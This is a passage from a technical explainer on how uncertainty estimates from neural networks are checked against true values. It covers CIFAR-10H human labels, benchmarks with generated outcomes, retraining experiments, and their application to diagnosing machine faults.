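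They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the uncertainty of an ordinary network and a version of the Mahalanobis distance trained to detect corrupted images. They took this as further evidence that ImageNet itself doesn't force the estimates to be correlated. The distance was the best detector of the corruptions it was trained on, but it lost its advantage when they were more severe. A low correlation is also easy to get, since random numbers would have a correlation of about zero with any estimate.

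Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true quantities can be correlated too. In their data, the correlation between Bayes risk and regret was 0.87 on CIFAR-10H and at most 0.62 on a group of eight datasets that includes plankton and tree species. A classifier that makes most of its avoidable errors on ambiguous images should have correlated estimates of the two uncertainties.

On CIFAR-10, this reply explains most of the correlation that Mucsányi and colleagues reported, although the networks were different. It is less convincing for ImageNet, where nobody has made the same calculation. The true correlation also depends on how the model is trained. When Paplhám and colleagues trained networks on the full range of people's labels instead of one label per image, the median correlation between total error and regret fell from 0.95 to 0.76 on the five of those eight datasets with stable regret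 rankings.

Wizgall and colleagues, who include Mucsányi, subtracted the true correlation from the estimated one on their partly artificial regression data and called the difference "excess entanglement". When they used the spread of the plausible functions as the true epistemic uncertainty, the true correlation averaged 0.42. The deep ensemble's estimates had a correlation of 0.36, and VLGP's had 0.51. Wizgall and colleagues concluded that by this definition the problem is less severe than the 2024 study suggested.

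However, this conclusion depends on how epistemic uncertainty is defined. If it is instead the model's error against the one function that generated the data, their figures imply a true correlation of only about 0.14, and the ensemble's estimates are too strongly correlated. This definition is the closest to the regret that Paplhám and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10H, where the correlation was 0.87. Because the true correlation can be as different as 0.14 and 0.87, no single cutoff can show whether a method has failed. A method can also match the true correlation and still give inaccurate estimates. VLGP had more excess entanglement than the ensemble, but its estimates agreed better with the true uncertainties.

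Datasets on which the true quantities clearly differ would give a fairer test, but they are rare. Paplhám and colleagues had two, Pig and Treeversity#6. They tested whether combining a method's two estimates helped decide which predictions to accept when both total error and regret had to stay low. For the median method, compared with the better of the two estimates alone, the best combination reduced the gap to the best possible decisions by only 4% on Pig and 9% on Treeversity#6.

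## How can uncertainty estimates be checked without these stand-ins?

An experimenter can check an uncertainty estimate against true values by collecting many labels for each input or by generating the outcomes from a process they chose.

### Fifty labels for each photograph

For each of the 10,000 photographs in CIFAR-10H, Paplhám and colleagues treat the shares of its fifty or so human labels as the true class probabilities, which lets them calculate a Bayes risk and a regret. Suppose 35 of 50 people label a blurry photograph "cat" and 15 label it "dog", while a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1. With log loss, the calculation has three steps:

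1. The best possible prediction is (0.7, 0.3), with an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737 = 0.88 bits. This is the Bayes risk.
2. The network's expected loss is 0.7 × 0.152 + 0.3 × 3.322 = 1.10 bits.
3. The regret is the difference, 0.22 bits.

The Bayes risk is thus the entropy of the true distribution p. The regret is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prediction q to p:

regret = p₁ log₂(p₁/q₁) + … + p_K log₂(p_K/q_K).

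If every member of a deep ensemble predicted (0.9, 0.1), its aleatoric estimate would be 0.47 bits, which is 0.41 bits too low, and its epistemic estimate would be zero, which is 0.22 bits too low. If the loss counted only wrong answers, the Bayes risk would be 0.3, and the regret would be zero because the network chooses the more likely class.

Fifty labels only approximate the true distribution. A small group of people tends to look more unanimous than a large one, so the calculated Bayes risk is too low on average and the regret is too high by the same amount. If the true probabilities were exactly (0.7, 0.3), the calculated regret would average about 0.24 bits with fifty labels and 0.39 bits with five, instead of the true 0.22.

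The measured regret shrinks with more training data, as epistemic uncertainty should. When Paplhám and colleagues retrained a network on increasingly large samples of CIFAR-10, its average regret fell from 3.2 bits with 2,000 images to 0.85 bits with 10,000. Another network, trained on 45,000 images with a different schedule, averaged 0.48 bits.

### Which methods find the avoidable errors?

Paplhám and colleagues tested fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H. For each method, they sorted the images by its epistemic estimate and calculated the average regret of the most certain image, the two most certain, and so on up to all 10,000. They averaged these values and rescaled the result so that a method scores 0 if it sorts the images by their true regret and about 1 if it sorts them at random.

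The table gives the results for five methods with log loss. SWAG repeatedly saves a network's weights late in training, fits a normal distribution to them, and samples new weights from it. "Average regret" is the value before rescaling.

| Method | Accuracy | Average regret | Score, epistemic estimate | Score, aleatoric estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential learning | 90.3% | 1.17 bits | 0.153 | 0.152 |
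| SWAG | 90.0% | 0.16 bits | 0.246 | 0.217 |
| Laplace approximation | 94.8% | 0.28 bits | 0.476 | 0.466 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.9% | 0.20 bits | 0.478 | 0.450 |
| Dropout (rate 0.5) | 93.4% | 0.33 bits | 0.557 | 0.517 |

Evidential learning has the best score of all fourteen methods but also the highest average regret. Its uncertainty estimates rank its avoidable errors well, but those errors are large. The rescaling removes differences in error size so that the estimates can be judged separately from the predictions. Someone choosing a method for practical use would need both the score and the average regret.

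The score also depends heavily on the loss. Evidential learning falls from first place to thirteenth when the loss is based on squared differences between probabilities. The deep ensemble ranks only eighth with log loss, although it was the best at detecting images from CIFAR-100.

For thirteen of the fourteen methods, the aleatoric estimate ranked the images by regret at least as well as the epistemic estimate did. The strong correlation between the true Bayes risk and regret on CIFAR-10H helps explain this. In evidential learning, the two estimates rank the images almost identically, with a correlation of 0.999. A method can therefore come first on this dataset without separating the two uncertainties.

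### The Pareto gap

Paplhám and colleagues also designed a measure that rewards separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose a user lets a model answer some questions and sends the rest to an expert. The user wants the model to answer as many as possible while limiting its average total error and average regret on those it answers.

These two limits can conflict. Suppose people split evenly between "cat" and "dog" on one image, and the network predicts the same split. The Bayes risk is 1 bit and the regret is zero. On a second image, everyone sees a cat, but the network gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55, so the Bayes risk is zero and the regret is 0.86 bits. The user should send the first image to the expert to limit total error, but send the second to limit regret.

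Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best rule takes a weighted sum of the Bayes risk and the regret, and accepts an image if the sum is below a threshold. The regret gets at least half the weight because it counts toward both limits. Changing the weights and the threshold gives all the Pareto-optimal trade-offs, where the user cannot improve the number of answers, the total error or the regret without making another worse.

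A real method has only its own estimates, so its user would weight those instead. The Pareto gap is the average distance between the best trade-offs and the nearest ones the method can reach, on a scale where 0 is optimal and a random ordering scores 1.

Two accurate estimates should help most on Pig and Treeversity#6, where the correlations between Bayes risk and regret were only −0.16 and 0.15 for networks trained on the full range of people's labels. But the median method improved by 4% and 9% there, which still left Pareto gaps of 0.40 and 0.28. The largest improvement on Treeversity#6 was 22%, from a variant of the deep ensemble that needs less compute and whose members share most of their weights.

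Even these gains are optimistic estimates, because the researchers chose the weights using the test images. The results on the two datasets are good evidence that current methods offer little useful separation there, but there are only two datasets, and both contain photographs.

### Real inputs with generated outcomes

Wizgall and colleagues avoid human labels by keeping the inputs of real datasets and replacing the outcomes. They build each test as follows:

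1. They take the inputs from one of 13 real tables, such as measurements of concrete or diamonds.
2. They choose a family of functions, with a probability for each function, and draw one function at random. This function is the truth.
3. They calculate its value for every input and add random noise with a variance that they have set.
4. They use Bayes' rule to work out how plausible each function in the family still is, given the training data.

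The noise variance from step 3 is the true aleatoric uncertainty. The true epistemic uncertainty comes from step 4, and for squared error it is

variance of the plausible functions + (model's prediction − their mean)².

Suppose the temperatures of a type of motor average 50 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C, and a sensor adds noise with the same standard deviation. Four readings from one motor average 55 °C. By Bayes' rule, the motor's plausible temperatures then have a mean of 54 °C and a variance of 3.2. If a model predicts 55 °C, its epistemic uncertainty is 3.2 + (55 − 54)² = 4.2, and the aleatoric uncertainty of the next reading is 16.

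If the motor's temperature is really 55 °C, the model's actual avoidable error is zero. But nobody could know that from four noisy readings, so Wizgall and colleagues use the expected error, 4.2, as their main reference value. They also compare the estimates with the variance alone and with the actual error.

The researchers used three families of functions: Gaussian processes, sums of decision trees, and small Bayesian neural networks. Combining these with the 13 tables, four patterns of noise, and two ways of selecting the training data gave 312 tasks, and they ran each task ten times. For each of 17 methods, they calculated the rank correlation between its estimates and the reference values.

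The average correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. The two best methods for both types were VLGP and SNGP-Het, a neural network whose last layer approximates a Gaussian process. The two worst were evidential learning and a method in which a second network learns to predict the first one's errors.

Evidential learning was the best method on CIFAR-10H with log loss and one of the worst on the generated tasks. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the two benchmarks used different versions of the method, one for classification and one for regression. The difference may also come from the correlation between true epistemic and true aleatoric uncertainty, which was at most about 0.3 in the generated tasks under the researchers' main definition of epistemic uncertainty. An estimate that mixes the two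 uncertainties is much less useful on those tasks than on CIFAR-10H.

The epistemic estimates from all 17 methods agreed better with the variance of the plausible functions than with the main reference value. In the motor example, these estimates would capture some of the 3.2 but tend to miss the 1 that comes from the model's off-center prediction.

With known reference values, researchers can also test explanations such as feature collapse, which de Jong and colleagues suspected in their networks. Wizgall and colleagues tried spectral normalization, a constraint on the weights that helps a network keep different inputs apart in its features. It raised the correlation with the main reference value by 0.10 to 0.11 for four methods that take their epistemic estimate from a single network's features. Strong weight decay, a more general constraint, raised it by at most half as much. Ensembles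 and dropout did not benefit, so feature collapse probably does not limit their estimates on these tables.

### Retraining on new datasets

An experimenter can also generate as many training sets as they want from a known process. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, used this to test which parts of epistemic uncertainty the usual methods capture. Their process has one input. On the left of the input's range, the true function oscillates quickly and there is almost no noise, while on the right the function is simple and the noise is strong.

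They drew 20 datasets from this process and trained ten networks on each, with different starting weights. The predictions of these 200 networks vary because of randomness in training and because the datasets contain different examples. The members of a deep ensemble all train on one dataset, so only the randomness in training can make them disagree.

The table compares the variance of the 200 networks' predictions with the epistemic estimates of three methods. Each member of the resampled ensemble trains on a random resample of the training data.

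| Training examples | 200 networks | Deep ensemble | Resampled ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| 500 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.008 |

With 100 examples, the deep ensemble's estimate is about a sixth of the full variance. Resampling did not help, though it should have, since it imitates drawing new datasets. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that existing methods underestimate epistemic uncertainty, but some of their estimates are too high, which they attribute to a failure to learn the data. With 100 examples, for instance, a Laplace approximation gave an estimate of 4.2, about a hundred times the full variance.

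Even the variance of all 200 networks is incomplete, because the networks can share an error. On the left, they smoothed over the oscillations, and their variance fell with more data although their predictions were still wrong. This error doesn't disappear from the estimates but moves into the aleatoric one. A network that learns to predict a mean and a variance will, on average, learn

learned variance = noise variance + (true mean − predicted mean)².

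If the noise variance is 0.01 and the prediction is off by 0.5, the network learns a variance of 0.26, so almost all of its aleatoric estimate is avoidable error.

Jiménez and colleagues also tried their method on a real dataset. They split the training data into 100 separate parts of 12,067 examples and trained five networks on each. This does not require knowing the true function, but it measures the uncertainty of networks trained on a hundredth of the data and cannot detect an error that all the networks share. It also requires over a million examples, so the bearing recordings would be far too few, particularly since each part would need its own bearings.

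Wizgall and colleagues object to this kind of reference value because it averages over datasets that one might have collected. An engineer whose only dataset contains no recordings from cold days needs to know how uncertain the model is on a cold day after training on that dataset. Conditioning on the actual training data, as Wizgall and colleagues do in step 4 of their method, gives that uncertainty, but only if the family of functions is known.

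### Applying these checks to machine faults

Human disagreement differs from sensor noise. People may disagree about which animal is in a photograph because it is blurry, but also because some are careless or don't know the animal. For a vibration recording, the relevant probability is how often such a recording comes from a worn bearing. Fifty engineers' opinions would estimate this probability well only if engineers were very good at reading vibrations.

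A network might detect a faint pattern that the engineers miss. If the engineers were split 70 to 30 in favor of "worn" and the network correctly gave "worn" a probability of 0.99, the calculation would still give the network a regret of 1.1 bits. Also, few signal datasets have repeated labels.

Generated outcomes need no annotators, but the tasks of Wizgall and colleagues cover only regression. They also derive formulas for classification with log loss, though nobody has yet run their benchmark on classification. In these formulas, the aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy over the plausible functions. The epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information plus the divergence between the model's prediction and the best prediction given only the training data. If every plausible function gives each input one certain label, the aleatoric uncertainty is zero, even when it is unclear which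 label is right.

The results also depend on the family of functions, since methods did better when the true function came from a family like their own. This may favor methods based on Gaussian processes in a third of the tasks. However, the best and worst methods were the same for all three families, and the average correlation between the families' rankings was about 0.7 for epistemic uncertainty and 0.9 for aleatoric uncertainty. All three families map a row of a table to a number. It would be much harder to specify a family that could produce realistic fault labels from 512 vibration readings.

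A withheld class tests how a model responds when the right answer is not on its list, which neither approach covers. Regret can't measure this because the motor classifier gives "cracked rotor" a probability of zero, so its log loss and regret are infinite whether it is confident or unsure. A withheld class can still show whether the model would have warned the engineer, using recordings of a real fault and the dataset's existing labels.

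Added noise lets an experimenter compare the same recording with and without a disturbance, at any strength. In CIFAR-10H, each photograph's ambiguity is fixed, and testing a blurred version of every image would take another 500,000 human labels for each level of blur. Wizgall and colleagues can vary their noise freely, but they add it to the outcomes, whereas a disturbance such as a passing truck affects the inputs.
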